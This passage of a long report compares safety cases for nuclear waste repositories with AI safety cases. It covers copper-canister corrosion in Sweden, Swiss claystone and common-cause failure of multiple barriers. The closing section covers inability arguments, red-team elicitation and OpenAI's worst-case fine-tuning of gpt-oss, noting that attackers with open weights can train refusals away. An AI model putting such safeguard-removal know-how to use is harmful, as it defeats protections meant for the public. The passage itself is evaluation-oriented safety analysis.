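In the same study, Johnson and colleagues found that making the clay more permeable to gas could lower or raise the calculated dose, depending on the tunnel seals. They were modelling carbon-14 that escapes with the gas from corroding steel, and they raised the clay's gas permeability tenfold, which sounds like a harsher assumption. When the seals leaked, the gas escaped along the access tunnels, and the dose fell slightly because more of the gas leaked into the clay first, where some of its carbon-14 decayed. When the seals were tight, the gas could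 get out only through the clay, and the higher permeability raised the dose from spent fuel about sixfold.

Whether permeable clay is a pessimistic assumption therefore depends on whether the seals leak. Nagra did not have to settle this, because it calculated the dose for both cases, and the highest was 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ millisieverts a year, less than a two-thousandth of the Swiss guideline. Running a model across the whole range of an input, under several sets of other assumptions, is an easy way to find such reversals, but it finds only those that the model contains. A model without access tunnels would not have shown that permeable clay could lower the dose.

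### The oxygen in a sealed tunnel

Defenders of bounding reply that bounds based on conserved quantities hardly depend on a model. A limited supply of a corrosive substance can destroy only a limited amount of metal, however fast the reaction runs. SKB uses this kind of argument for its copper canisters in Sweden.

SKB plans to place 6,000 canisters about 470 metres down at Forsmark, on the Baltic coast. Each has a cast-iron insert for strength and a copper shell 5 centimetres thick to resist corrosion. According to accepted chemistry, copper hardly corrodes in pure water that contains no oxygen, and groundwater at that depth contains none. But the tunnels will still hold some air when workers seal them. Lilja (2010), in *Corrosion calculations report for the safety assessment SR-Site*, calculated how much copper the oxygen in that air could destroy:

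depth of corrosion = N × f × M / (ρ × A)

N is the number of moles of oxygen, f is the number of copper atoms each oxygen molecule can oxidise, M is the mass of a mole of copper (0.0635 kilograms), ρ is the density of copper (about 8,900 kilograms per cubic metre) and A is the area of copper that corrodes.

Each canister's share of the repository is its own deposition hole and a six-metre length of tunnel. Lilja worked out that the clay in this space would hold 50.8 cubic metres of air in its pores and gaps. Oxygen makes up 21% of air, and a mole of gas takes up 0.0224 cubic metres, so

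N = 50.8 × 0.21 / 0.0224 = 476 moles

Lilja assumed that every oxygen molecule oxidises four copper atoms. That is the pessimistic choice, since copper can also form an oxide that uses up twice as much oxygen per atom. With the canister's full surface of 17.7 square metres, the result is

476 × 4 × 0.0635 / (8,900 × 17.7) = 0.00077 metres

or about 0.77 millimetres, 1.5% of the shell. If all the oxygen attacked only the lid and the top tenth of the canister, it would eat 5.5 millimetres deep, about a ninth of the way through. Lilja did not need to know how fast copper corrodes, or how much of the oxygen minerals and microbes would use up first (probably nearly all of it).

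The calculation contains a harmless mistake. Lilja used an old tunnel height of 5.8 metres instead of 4.8, and noted that this slightly overstates the trapped oxygen. The direction of the error is clear because a taller tunnel holds more air.

### The claim that copper corrodes without oxygen

The amount of available oxygen limits the damage only if copper needs oxygen to corrode. If copper also reacts with water, the groundwater can corrode it, and the groundwater never runs out. The Swedish chemist Gunnar Hultquist claimed in 1986 that copper does react this way, but other researchers disputed it at the time. Hultquist, Peter Szakálos and others revived the claim in 2007.

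Their apparatus had a lower chamber holding copper in water and an empty chamber above it, separated by a palladium foil, which lets only hydrogen through. When copper takes oxygen from water, it releases hydrogen. Accepted chemistry predicts that the reaction stops once the hydrogen reaches a pressure of about a millionth of a millibar. The group measured up to one millibar. Hultquist, Graham and colleagues (2013), in *Corrosion of copper in distilled water without molecular oxygen*, again presented hydrogen as evidence that the copper was corroding.

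The accepted figure also depends on a list, because chemists calculate it from the known compounds of copper, oxygen and hydrogen. The group suggested that an unknown compound was driving the reaction. Other researchers have since searched for one by computation and experiment, and found none stable enough to drive it.

Lilja included a what-if calculation in the 2010 report, although the scientific basis for the reaction was in dispute. It takes the group's pressure of one millibar as correct. The reaction then continues only as fast as hydrogen can diffuse away through the clay, and

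depth of corrosion = 2 × (M / ρ) × D × c × t / d

Here D is the rate at which hydrogen diffuses through the clay, c its concentration at the canister, t the time and d the thickness of the clay, about 35 centimetres. The formula includes a factor of two because two copper atoms react for every hydrogen molecule. Over a million years, it gives 0.12 millimetres of corrosion. With the accepted pressure, it gives less than the width of a copper atom. In a harsher version, where groundwater had eroded part of the clay and carried the hydrogen off faster, the worst-placed canister lost 3.1 millimetres.

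This result is useful, but it is not a bound in the way the oxygen calculation is. It assumes that the reaction stops at one millibar and that nothing consumes the hydrogen near the copper. Lilja called the diffusion rate very uncertain and used the value for water.

Szakálos and Seetharaman (2012) criticized SKB's whole method in *Corrosion of copper canister*, which the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM) had commissioned as an outside opinion on SKB's application. They pointed out that Forsmark is so dry that the holes around the canisters may take up to 1,000 years to fill with water. Until then, hot copper would sit in a damp gas containing traces of hydrogen sulphide and nitrogen compounds, which speed up corrosion. They argued that copper in such a gas takes most of its oxygen from moisture, so a balance that counts only oxygen gas has no scientific support.

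They cited an experiment in which copper lost more than 0.1 millimetres a year at only 40°C, in humid air with 1.7 parts per million of hydrogen sulphide. At that rate a 5-centimetre shell would last less than 500 years. However, laboratory air contains plenty of oxygen, unlike a sealed tunnel. The experiment shows how fast copper can corrode while the reactants last, and the mass balance shows how long the supply of one of them could last. The two sides disagree about whether moisture can keep the corrosion going after the oxygen has gone, and neither the experiment nor the mass balance settles that.

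### The court and the government

Swedish law required two reviews of the application, one under nuclear law by SSM and one under environmental law by a court. Both bodies reported to the government on 23 January 2018, and they disagreed. In SSM's *Pronouncement on repository applications made to the Swedish Government*, the regulator recommended approval. The Land and Environment Court (2018) was satisfied with the site, the rock and the clay, but not with the canister. It found significant uncertainty about five things:

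- corrosion in oxygen-free water
- pitting caused by sulphide
- cracking caused by sulphide in copper under stress
- hydrogen making the copper brittle
- the effect of radiation on the last three of these

The court acknowledged that SKB's calculated risk was well below the limit, and that this left some room for further uncertainty. It still could not conclude that the repository met the limit, because SKB's analysis had not fully accounted for the five uncertainties. A safety margin covers only errors smaller than the margin, and nobody had shown how large the errors here might be. Lilja's what-if calculation was already seven years old, but the court found considerable uncertainty about oxygen-free water that the safety analysis had not taken into account.

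The court did accept SKB's pessimistic assumptions about earthquakes. SKB had overestimated their frequency and assumed that every fault zone would become active again, and the court judged the remaining uncertainty to be low. More earthquakes are worse for a canister, so these assumptions clearly erred on the safe side. With copper, by contrast, the parties disagreed about which reactions take place at all.

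SSM had mainly asked how much damage the disputed processes could do, given what site investigations had shown about the rock and the clay, rather than whether anyone could rule them out altogether. Both approaches are reasonable, but SSM's works only if the rock and clay limit every process that matters.

In SKB's *The Land and Environment Court's statement in the environmental licensing process*, managing director Eva Halldén acknowledged that the company had not fully answered the court's questions. The government gave SKB a chance to respond in June 2018 (SSM, *Final repository for radioactive waste and spent nuclear fuel*). *Supplementary information on canister integrity issues* (Hedin, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) provided the response.

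Most of their answer on oxygen-free water came from new experiments, two of which SKB had paid for. A group at Uppsala University repeated the two-chamber test with cleaner copper and purer water, and found no hydrogen that it could attribute to corrosion. After up to 29 months, less than one atomic layer of copper had oxidised. If corrosion had produced the hydrogen measured in the earlier tests, it would have oxidised tens of layers.

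Micans, a laboratory in Gothenburg, sealed copper in test tubes of water at 70°C for up to three years. Only the type of copper meant for the canisters gave off hydrogen, and it did so at a similar rate when dry. Heating this copper in a vacuum at 400°C for an hour stopped the release, so the hydrogen had been inside the metal from the start. Hedin and colleagues suspect that the steel walls of the original apparatus gave off hydrogen in a similar way, since the group's papers of 2011 and 2015 reported no measurements without copper.

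Hultquist's group had also reported visible corrosion of copper after 15 years in flasks sealed with palladium, but none in flasks with glass stoppers. A Finnish researcher, Ollila, repeated the experiment in a gas without oxygen and saw no corrosion. In ordinary air, the copper in the palladium-sealed flask corroded again, so air had probably leaked past the seal.

Hedin and colleagues also updated the what-if calculation. They took the rate at which hydrogen had escaped in the critics' own experiments, assumed that all of it came from corrosion, and allowed for the heat of the early years. They calculated that the copper would lose about one millimetre in a million years. The result doesn't depend on the earlier assumptions about the clay, because the hydrogen in those experiments could leave the copper almost freely. Reviewers for SSM (2019) found no corroborated evidence that the reaction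 happens, and accepted one millimetre as an upper pessimistic bound on its effects.

That bound depends on how one interprets the measurements. Hultquist and colleagues claimed in 2015 that their measurements indicated 10 to 100 nanometres of corrosion a year at room temperature. At 10 nanometres a year, the shell would lose a fifth of its thickness in a million years. At 100, it would be gone in 500,000 years. Hedin and colleagues reply that the critics' data do not support those rates. The experiments also used pure water, so a bound based on them does not rule out faster corrosion in groundwater, where Szakálos and Seetharaman argue that chloride makes copper react more readily.

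The repeated experiments are much better evidence than the what-if result, and Hedin and colleagues nearly agree. They write that a harmless what-if result would not be enough to dismiss the claim, because if a reaction that accepted chemistry forbids did occur, it would show that nobody properly understood how copper corrodes in water. All the other corrosion estimates would also be in doubt.

The government approved the repository on 27 January 2022. The court has since granted the environmental permit, which lets SKB begin preparatory work, according to World Nuclear News' *Environmental permit granted for Swedish repository*. On 18 June 2026 the government approved the next stage of the national research programme, according to Regeringskansliet's press release *Regeringen godkänner fortsatt program för slutförvar* (2026).

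Finland has gone further with canisters of the same materials. Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026) reports that STUK found in August that the Olkiluoto plant met the safety requirements, after the regulator and its outside experts spent more than 250 person-years on the project. The operating licence followed in October. Monitoring buried canisters is unlikely to settle the argument about corrosion in oxygen-free water in either country. Copper in large field tests typically loses a total of 0.2 to 10 micrometres, mostly to leftover oxygen, so a loss of one nanometre a year would be too small to distinguish.

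### What conservation laws leave out

The critics in the Swedish dispute asked whether SKB had counted every substance that attacks copper and every route by which those substances could reach it. Nobody questioned the conservation of matter. Lilja's results show that a simple count can handle only a few of the threats. The table gives the copper loss from a 5-centimetre shell.

| Source of attack | What limits it | Copper lost, in millimetres |
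|---|---|---|
| Oxygen trapped at closure | Amount present | 0.77, or 5.5 if concentrated at the top |
| Pyrite, a sulphur mineral in the clay | Amount present | 0.1 to 0.9 at the side, 0.4 to 2.9 at the lid |
| Oxygen in meltwater from an ice sheet | Flow of water over 1,000 years | 0.3, or up to 6 if the clay has eroded |
| Water itself, if the critics are right | Escape of hydrogen | 0.12, or 3.1 if the clay has eroded |
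| Sulphide in groundwater, if the clay has eroded | Flow of water and its sulphide content | The whole shell, in a few positions |

Only the first two rows are true mass balances, and even the first holds only if no more air enters the tunnel. Szakálos and Seetharaman expected air from the open main tunnel to keep seeping in through cracks in the rock during the repository's decades of operation. The bound leaves room for a good deal of this extra air. If the oxygen spread evenly, the tunnel would have to refill with air about 65 times before the shell corroded through. If all of it attacked the top of the canister, about nine refills would be enough.

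Lilja used the highest oxygen concentration theoretically possible in meltwater, which is a physical limit. But the result also assumes that the edge of the ice stays in one place for 1,000 years. SKB chose that figure to be pessimistic, based on a judgement about how glaciers behave.

Groundwater keeps bringing more sulphide, so there is no fixed total. In Lilja's main calculation, four canister positions had enough flow for the copper to fail within a million years, the earliest after about 200,000. Each failed only when the analysts paired it with the highest sulphide concentration measured at the site, 0.12 millimoles per litre. That figure comes from a single water sample and is about ten times the next-highest measurement. In ten simulations of the rock, the expected number of failed canisters was 0.12. It fell to 0.06 when Lilja left the sample out, and rose to 0.21 when Lilja added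 a data point twice as high as that sample.

The next borehole could exceed the highest value sampled so far, because that value is not a physical limit. Szakálos and Seetharaman cite groundwater with 25 to 250 times as much sulphide, though not from Forsmark. SKB's case on this threat therefore relies on sampling and probabilities, which a mass balance cannot replace.

A mass balance can also give a limit that is certainly high enough but too high to rule anything out. The court had asked about the "sauna effect", in which a hot canister boils off the incoming groundwater and the salt left behind makes corrosion worse. Hedin and colleagues first assumed that all the water evaporated for 1,000 years. With an inflow of 5,300 litres a year, the hole would collect 61 tonnes of salt, more than twice the weight of the dry clay in it.

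To rule out a build-up of salt, researchers had to study how vapour behaves. In tests, most of the vapour condensed in the clay before it could escape, and in simulations liquid water reached the canister within 2 to 35 years. They concluded that hardly any salt would build up. This is probably right, but it depends on the kind of process model that a mass balance was supposed to make unnecessary.

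An upper limit on the total loss of copper does not limit the depth of the deepest hole. Most of SKB's calculations assume that sulphide reacts instantly at the copper surface, so that its concentration there is zero. This assumption is pessimistic about the total loss, because it makes sulphide diffuse towards the canister as fast as possible. But it may be optimistic about the shape of the damage. In laboratory tests, copper formed a loose, porous film when the surface concentration was near zero, and a compact one when sulphide arrived faster than the copper could use it up. Pitting requires a compact film that protects most of the surface while corrosion concentrates on a few weak points. Hedin and colleagues rule pitting out because nobody has seen a film protect copper like this under natural conditions, even at sulphide levels far above those at Forsmark.

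SKB could not rule out a milder form of uneven attack, called micro-galvanic corrosion, at the highest sulphide levels that might occur where the clay has eroded. Its 2011 safety assessment had not allowed for this. When SKB recalculated the dose on a pessimistic reading of the evidence, the peak dose hardly changed, and the risk stayed at about a tenth of the limit. The omission mattered little, but SKB learned this only by doing the new calculation.

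The reasons for leaving a process off the list can change too. In 2010 Lilja excluded stress corrosion cracking because it needed conditions that could exist only while some oxygen remained, and because there was no evidence that cracks would keep growing afterwards. By 2019 laboratories had found microscopic cracks in stretched copper exposed to sulphide. Hedin and colleagues argued that these cracks appear only with more sulphide than could reach a canister at Forsmark. Stress corrosion cracking is still excluded, but its exclusion now depends on an estimate of how much sulphide gets through the clay.

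Conservation laws deserve more trust than process models in the sense that nobody expects them to fail. In Sweden they established how much harm the trapped oxygen could do, but they could not be used to show that the list of threats was complete. Most additions to it came from opponents of the project and new experiments. A developer that relies on bounds therefore has good reason to pay for hostile reviews, as SSM did in 2012.

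One SKB calculation does not require a list of corrosion processes. Hedin and colleagues assumed that every canister had a hole in it from a very early date, whatever the cause, and calculated a risk roughly equal to the regulatory limit. In that case only the clay and the rock hold back the radioactive material, so the result holds only if whatever breached the canisters did not also damage the clay or the rock.

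## Whether several barriers give independent protection

The calculation in which every Swedish canister leaks from an early date relies on the clay and the rock to make up for the copper. Designers include several barriers so that the others can compensate if one fails. Experts may be wrong about copper, clay or rock, but if any one of the three could keep the dose down by itself, they need to be right about only one. Nuclear engineers call this defence in depth. NRC's *Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes in a Proposed Geologic Repository* (2001), the final licensing rule for Yucca Mountain, adopts the principle on the grounds that a repository with several barriers will better tolerate unanticipated failures.

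Sceptics agree that copper, clay and rock are very different materials. They doubt that the three would fail separately.

### How a common cause changes the odds

Suppose that each of three barriers has a 1% chance of failing, and that the failure of one has no effect on the others. The chance that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Now add a common cause, a single event with a probability of 0.1% that destroys all three at once. If c is the probability of the common cause and p the chance that a barrier fails for its own reasons, then

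chance that all fail = c + (1 − c) × p³ = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001

which is about a thousand times higher than before. Nearly all of it comes from the common cause.

The common cause is hard to notice when the barriers are studied one at a time, because it raises each barrier's chance of failing only from 1% to about 1.1%. But once one barrier has failed, the chance that the other two have also failed is about one in 11, compared with one in 10,000 without the common cause. Adding a fourth barrier of the same quality leaves the chance of total failure at about one in 1,000 if the common cause destroys that barrier too. Without a common cause, the fourth barrier would cut the chance to one in 100 million. The same arithmetic applies to other layered protections, including the safeguards around AI models.

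The percentages are invented, and no repository has a failure record that could replace them. Barriers also tend to weaken gradually rather than fail outright. Even so, the NRC's draft of the Yucca Mountain rule, *Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes in a Proposed Geologic Repository* (1999), concedes the sceptics' main point, that a repository's barriers "cannot and should not be considered either truly independent or totally redundant".

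### What can defeat several barriers at once

Heat from spent fuel could weaken both the clay and the rock around a canister. In the Swedish design, the heat might alter the clay next to the canister so that it loses its swelling pressure. SKB's main safety report, *Long-term safety for the final repository for spent nuclear fuel at Forsmark* (2011), could not entirely exclude this. Heat can also make the surrounding rock crack and flake, which makes it considerably easier for radionuclides to pass from the clay into the groundwater. Several of the report's calculations assume that this has happened around every canister.

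An ice sheet could damage both the clay and the canisters. SKB lists two key issues, that meltwater may erode the clay and that earthquakes after the ice retreats may break canisters. An earthquake breaks a canister when the rock slips along a fracture that crosses it, and the slip may also weaken the rock barrier by letting more water through the fracture. SKB's analysts therefore assumed that the rock would not hold back any radionuclides from these canisters. They also calculated a case in which water then washed away the clay around the broken canister, and added the result to the highest risk they had found from corrosion. The total was still about a tenth of the Swedish limit.

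Gas can spread a failure from one barrier to the next. If water gets into a damaged Swedish canister, the iron insert corrodes and gives off hydrogen. The clay holds the gas in until the pressure reaches about 20 megapascals, then fractures. Gas escapes until the pressure falls to about 10 megapascals, so about half of it is released in one pulse, and SKB expects neither the clay nor the rock to delay it much. If the pressure had built up under an ice sheet that then melted quickly, about four-fifths could escape. The gas can carry carbon-14 and radon. SKB put the highest dose at 7.2 microsieverts, from radon in a house, which is about half of the 14 microsieverts a year that correspond to the risk limit. The calculation pessimistically ignores any decay on the way up, although radon has a half-life of only 3.8 days. But it covers only one canister, and if two or more released gas under the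 same house in the same year, the dose could reach the limit.

A borehole can pass through every barrier above the waste without damaging the rest of the repository. The US National Academy of Sciences found no scientific way to estimate how likely this is. It proposed that regulators assume one borehole, drilled through a canister to the groundwater below, and require the resulting risk to stay within the ordinary limit. The NRC adopted a version of this test. The developer assumes that drilling happens as soon as a waste package is weak enough for drillers to go through without noticing, and counts only the radionuclides that water carries down the hole. Some commenters wanted the test to assume several boreholes, because mineral prospectors rarely drill only one, but the rule kept to one. A single borehole bypasses several barriers for only one canister out of thousands, whereas an error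 about how copper corrodes could affect every canister.

Such an error would also matter more if it concerned something that several barriers depend on, such as the amount of water at Yucca Mountain. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Repository Safety Strategy* (1998) calls the amount of water reaching the waste packages the most important factor in containing the waste, because it affects everything from the life of the packages to the movement of radionuclides. The department estimated that about 7 millimetres of water a year percolated through the rock at the depth of the repository, and that the long-term average might be around 40. If these estimates were too low, the packages would probably corrode sooner than expected, the waste would escape faster, and the rock would hold it back for less time. The department was considering extra barriers, such as a ceramic coating on the packages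 and a shield to keep drips off them. These would have added protection, but they would have been exposed to the same water.

A shared error can do harm just by making every barrier more likely to fail. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the experts have misunderstood the groundwater, and that each of the three barriers then has a 50% chance of failing. The chance that all three fail for this reason is 0.01 × 0.5³, or about one in 800. That is slightly higher than the chance of failure from the common cause in the earlier example, even though no single event strikes all the barriers.

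An analyst who knows that one barrier is poorly understood can assume that it gives no protection. Reviewers for the OECD's nuclear agency, NEA (2011), noted that SKB acknowledged it did not fully understand how the clay erodes, and asked whether SKB would fill that gap as well as relying on pessimistic assumptions. At its most pessimistic, SKB assumed that water flowed freely past every canister from the start. That covers any mistake about how quickly the clay erodes, but not one about how much water flows through the rock.

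### Removing barriers from the calculation

In its 2011 safety report, SKB calculated the doses that would result from removing barriers, one at a time and in combination. The table compares these doses with natural background radiation, which SKB took as 1 millisievert a year, and with the dose that corresponds to the risk limit, 0.014 millisieverts a year.

| Protection assumed lost from the start | Calculated dose |
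|---|---|
| Part of the clay around every canister | At most about a tenth of the limit |
| Every canister | Never above background, and less than ten times the limit after 10,000 years |
| Every canister and part of the clay around it | Five to ten times background in the first few centuries, then much as in the row above |
| Canisters, clay and the rock's ability to hold back radionuclides | In the range of sieverts a year for the first 1,000 years, then comparable to background after 10,000 |
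| Every canister, with the fuel and its metal parts breaking down in 100 years | Still above background after 10,000 years |

SKB called the loss of every canister completely unrealistic, and meant these cases only to illustrate what each barrier does. The Swedish regulator, SSM, commissioned a check of calculations of this type, published as *Reproduction of SKB's Canister Failure Calculations* (2014). In a later safety report, SKB included hypothetical canister failures for the same purpose, although it had concluded that canisters would not fail in those ways.

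Losing the clay alone does little harm, because on average only 0.17 of the 6,000 copper canisters fail within a million years. Losing the canisters alone is much worse. The other barriers keep the dose at or below natural background radiation, but that background is about 70 times the dose that corresponds to the limit. SKB concluded that the repository complies only if most of the canisters hold. (Its 2019 calculation with a hole in every canister gave a lower result, roughly at the limit.) The clay and the rock could therefore prevent a disaster if the copper failed, but SKB could not count on them alone to meet the legal standard.

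In the table, the dose with failed canisters is about the same with or without the clay after the first 1,000 years. One reason is that the clay mostly holds back radionuclides that stick to it, and these contribute little to the total dose. Another is that the clay's main function is to protect the copper, which these cases assume has already failed. In *Understanding controls on the performance of engineered barrier systems*, written for the Environment Agency in England, Bond, Egan and colleagues (2010) also found that the clay delays the release of iodine-129 and other long-lived radionuclides that hardly stick to it, but does not reduce it. They concluded that the clay's key role is to keep the canister intact for as long as necessary. The copper and the clay therefore do not give two independent chances of stopping an iodine release, because the copper is more likely to fail if the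 clay does, and the clay can only slow the iodine down if the copper fails first.

None of SKB's cases removed the rock completely. Where the table mentions the rock, the analysts removed only its ability to hold back radionuclides in its fractures. They kept its low water flow, its favourable chemistry and the finding that only about one in six canister positions lies on a fracture that carries water. They also assumed that the tunnel backfill and seals worked. If geologists have misjudged the groundwater, several doses in the table could be too low at the same time. For example, if every position lay on such a fracture and had a similar flow, about six times as many canisters could leak directly into moving water. Removing barriers from a model tests the dependencies the analysts thought of, but not whatever the remaining barriers have in common.

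Analysts for Yucca Mountain called the removal of a barrier from the model "neutralisation". In 2002 some of them reversed the process, starting with no barriers and adding them in groups, first the waste itself, then the natural barriers, and finally the packages and other engineered parts. Together, the barriers reduced the peak of the mean dose by a factor of 100 trillion. The rock between the repository and the water table made the largest difference.

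A ranking like this depends on the order in which the analysts add the barriers. Suppose that unprotected waste would release 1,000 units a year, and that slow-dissolving fuel, a clay buffer, or both together would limit this to 10. Whichever barrier the analysts add first appears to cut the release a hundredfold, and the other appears to do nothing. If they instead remove the barriers one at a time from the complete system, neither removal changes the release, although losing both would raise it from 10 units to 1,000. Developers therefore need to remove barriers in combination as well as one at a time, as SKB did.

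Pessimistic assumptions can distort the ranking too. In February 2012 international reviewers asked SKB whether best estimates would have changed the relative importance of its barriers, or which radionuclides dominated the dose. The early doses in the fourth row of the table suggest that they might have. Most of that dose comes from silver-108m in the control rods stored with some of the fuel. SKB assumed that the silver alloy corroded immediately, and noted that a more realistic treatment would probably cut the total dose at least tenfold in the first century, and by more after that. The assumption therefore gave the clay and the rock more silver to hold back than they would probably face in reality.

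### Two American rules

American regulators have tried two ways of making a developer provide several barriers. The first, a 1983 rule known as 10 CFR 60.113, set a target for each main part of the repository. According to a summary in eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, the waste packages had to contain the waste almost completely for a period that the NRC would choose, between 300 and 1,000 years. After that, no more than one part in 100,000 of any radionuclide could escape from the engineered barriers each year. A third target covered how long groundwater took to travel away from the repository.

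The NRC chose separate targets for the barriers because methods for calculating the performance of a whole repository were then at an early stage. It had considered using worst-case assumptions to make up for the uncertainty but decided this was impractical. Most commenters on the draft wanted a single standard for the whole system. The NRC kept the separate targets because it thought barriers could be chosen to act independently, and that each target would be easier to check than the total dose.

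Its own staff tested the targets on a hypothetical repository. In many but not all cases, meeting them made the repository more likely to meet the expected overall standard. Nobody had derived the targets from a dose or a level of risk, so a repository could meet every target and still fail the overall standard, or miss a target and pass. For example, a canister that lasted 200 years would have failed the rule even in a rock that let nothing through for a million years.

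The containment and release targets were also a weak test for common causes of failure. The wording reproduced by FindLaw required designers to meet them "assuming anticipated processes and events". A developer could therefore comply by showing that each barrier would perform well under expected conditions, without examining unexpected events that might damage them all.

The NRC proposed in 1999 to drop the targets for Yucca Mountain, and did so in 2001 in 10 CFR Part 63. Its main technical reason was that the targets had turned out not to be independent checks. Analysts estimated package life, release rate and groundwater travel time from much the same data as the total dose, so the estimates shared many uncertainties. Package life and release rate also both depended on how much water was available. The NRC believed that methods for assessing the whole system had improved enough to replace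 the targets. It worried that meeting them would cost a great deal without making anyone safer, and the National Academy of Sciences had warned that separate targets might lead to a worse design.

The new rule requires the developer to identify the barriers that matter, including at least one natural and one engineered, and to describe what each can do and the technical basis for that description. The NRC wanted a repository that was "not wholly dependent on a single barrier", but it set no minimum performance for any barrier. The developer may decide which barriers to rely on most and how to describe them.

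Supporters of the old targets reasonably objected that this put too much trust in one large calculation. Under FindLaw's *Requirements for multiple barriers*, the description of each barrier must rest on the same technical basis as the performance assessment, so if that assessment misjudges the groundwater, the descriptions will repeat the mistake. The NRC gave an example of information that did not depend on the other barriers, which was that the rock may delay many radionuclides by more than 10,000 years, whether or not the waste packages have failed. But more water than expected could corrode the packages and shorten that delay, so the two barriers might still weaken together.

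Restoring the old targets would not have solved this, because analysts would have used the same understanding of the water to show that the repository met them. The new rule is better at revealing common causes in one respect, because it requires the performance assessment to include unlikely events and follow their effects on all the barriers together. But it lets a developer describe a barrier that contributes very little and still count it as one of several.

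### The Swiss repository and its clay

Nagra's design for a Swiss repository has several barriers, but in its calculations most of the protection comes from one of them, the claystone. The life of the canisters hardly affects the dose. Vietor and colleagues contrast this with repositories in hard rock, where canister life matters much more. The claystone at the site Nagra has now chosen is 250 metres thick, and there is little pressure difference to push water through it. The international reviewers of 2004 credited Nagra's good what-if results largely to the clay.

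On a favourable reading, this reliance on the clay makes the repository robust, because it would stay safe even if all its manufactured parts performed badly. A bad batch of welds could weaken many canisters without endangering anyone, and there is more evidence about the clay than there could be about a new steel canister. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's reviewers noted that laboratory and field experiments, theory and studies of natural systems all supported Nagra's view of the rock. They considered it reasonable to treat the clay as uniform and to extend measurements from the Benken borehole and the Mont Terri underground laboratory over a wide region. They also judged that the dependence of the what-if results on the clay strengthened Nagra's case. The clay lets hardly any water through, binds many radionuclides and seals its own cracks, so it would still give some protection if one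 of these properties were worse than expected.

On a less favourable reading, Nagra relies on one barrier, the clay, and its other barriers could not replace it. The clay's useful properties all belong to the same rock, and geologists infer them from the same boreholes and tests. Five 50-metre sections of a 250-metre layer would not be independent barriers, because one undetected fault could cut through all of them. None of Nagra's 2002 what-if cases removed the clay altogether.

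How well the canisters could substitute for the clay depends on how quickly the radionuclide decays. If a canister lasts 10,000 years, about 70% of the carbon-14 decays inside it, but only about 0.04% of the iodine-129. Caesium-137, with a half-life of 30 years, is almost all gone after 1,000 years. The canister would therefore hold the caesium until it had decayed, even if the clay stopped nothing, but it would barely reduce the amount of iodine released, which is the main source of the dose from spent fuel.

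Gas from corroding steel in the engineered barriers can also put the clay at risk. The 2004 reviewers thought Nagra had dealt with gas well enough for that stage of the project, but that scientists' understanding of how gas moves through such rock was "not yet fully mature". A thicker steel canister would last longer but give off more gas in total. The reviewers called copper a useful alternative to steel.

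Both readings are right, but they apply to different mistakes. The Swiss repository can tolerate almost any engineering error, but much less error about the clay. Roughly the reverse is true in Sweden, where the rock only modestly reduces the dose from corroded canisters and mainly provides the still, oxygen-free water in which copper lasts. Having 6,000 canisters protects Sweden well against individual faults such as bad welds, but a mistake about copper would affect all of them. Switzerland relies on a single body of rock, which has a much longer record than any canister.

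Neither country's barriers achieve the one-in-a-million odds of failure that three independent barriers would have, and a developer that multiplied the barriers' separate chances of failure would overstate its case. Nagra has good evidence about the clay and can reasonably rely mainly on it, provided that it says so openly and focuses its research on fractures and gas. The canisters still matter. The Swiss regulator requires them to last at least 1,000 years, whereas the United States dropped this kind of single-barrier target for Yucca Mountain. Caesium-137 goes through 33 half-lives in that time, so hardly any would be left to escape even if Nagra were wrong about the clay.

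## Upper bounds on what an AI model can do

Publishing an AI model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, is about as final as sealing a waste repository. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, and nobody can recall the copies, so the company has to judge beforehand what the worst of those people could do with it. Researchers have proposed that AI developers justify such decisions with safety cases. The comparison with waste repositories is original to this report.

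Forecasts of AI progress have been unreliable. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several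 years.

Most of these errors were dangerous, because a developer who relied on the forecasts would have prepared too late for what the models could do. An upper bound seems to avoid this problem because it applies to an existing model, which the developer can test before deciding.

### The inability argument

In an inability argument, the developer claims that a model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous task, even if someone removes every restriction on it. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues noted in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) that developers were then relying mainly on this argument.

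Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out the usual steps. A red team, whose members play the part of attackers, lists the ways in which people could cause serious harm with the unrestricted model. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are stand-ins chosen so that a model too weak for them would also be too weak for the real thing. The developer trains the model specifically to do the proxy tasks and shows that it still fails. If all goes well, then

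ability an attacker can bring out ≤ ability the testers brought out < ability the harm requires

The first inequality holds only if the testers are at least as good as the attackers at thinking of strategies and at getting the most out of the model, which researchers call elicitation. This must remain true for as long as people use the model. The second inequality depends on how hard the proxy tasks are. A proxy easier than the real task gives a conservative bound, since a model that cannot answer exam questions about a laboratory procedure is unlikely to guide a beginner through it. If the proxy is harder than the real task, a model that fails it may still be able to do the real task.

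The right-hand side of the formula is also vaguer than a dose limit. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of a model whose help with a biological weapon would make an amateur "meaningfully" more dangerous. Someone has to decide what "meaningfully" covers and which weapons count before anyone can test for this. Running the full experiment would be unethical, so the only evidence comes from the proxies.

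### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, to estimate its worst-case risk. Developers of other open-weight models had reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. As Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, refusal rates don't measure worst-case risk, because an attacker who has the weights can train the refusals away.

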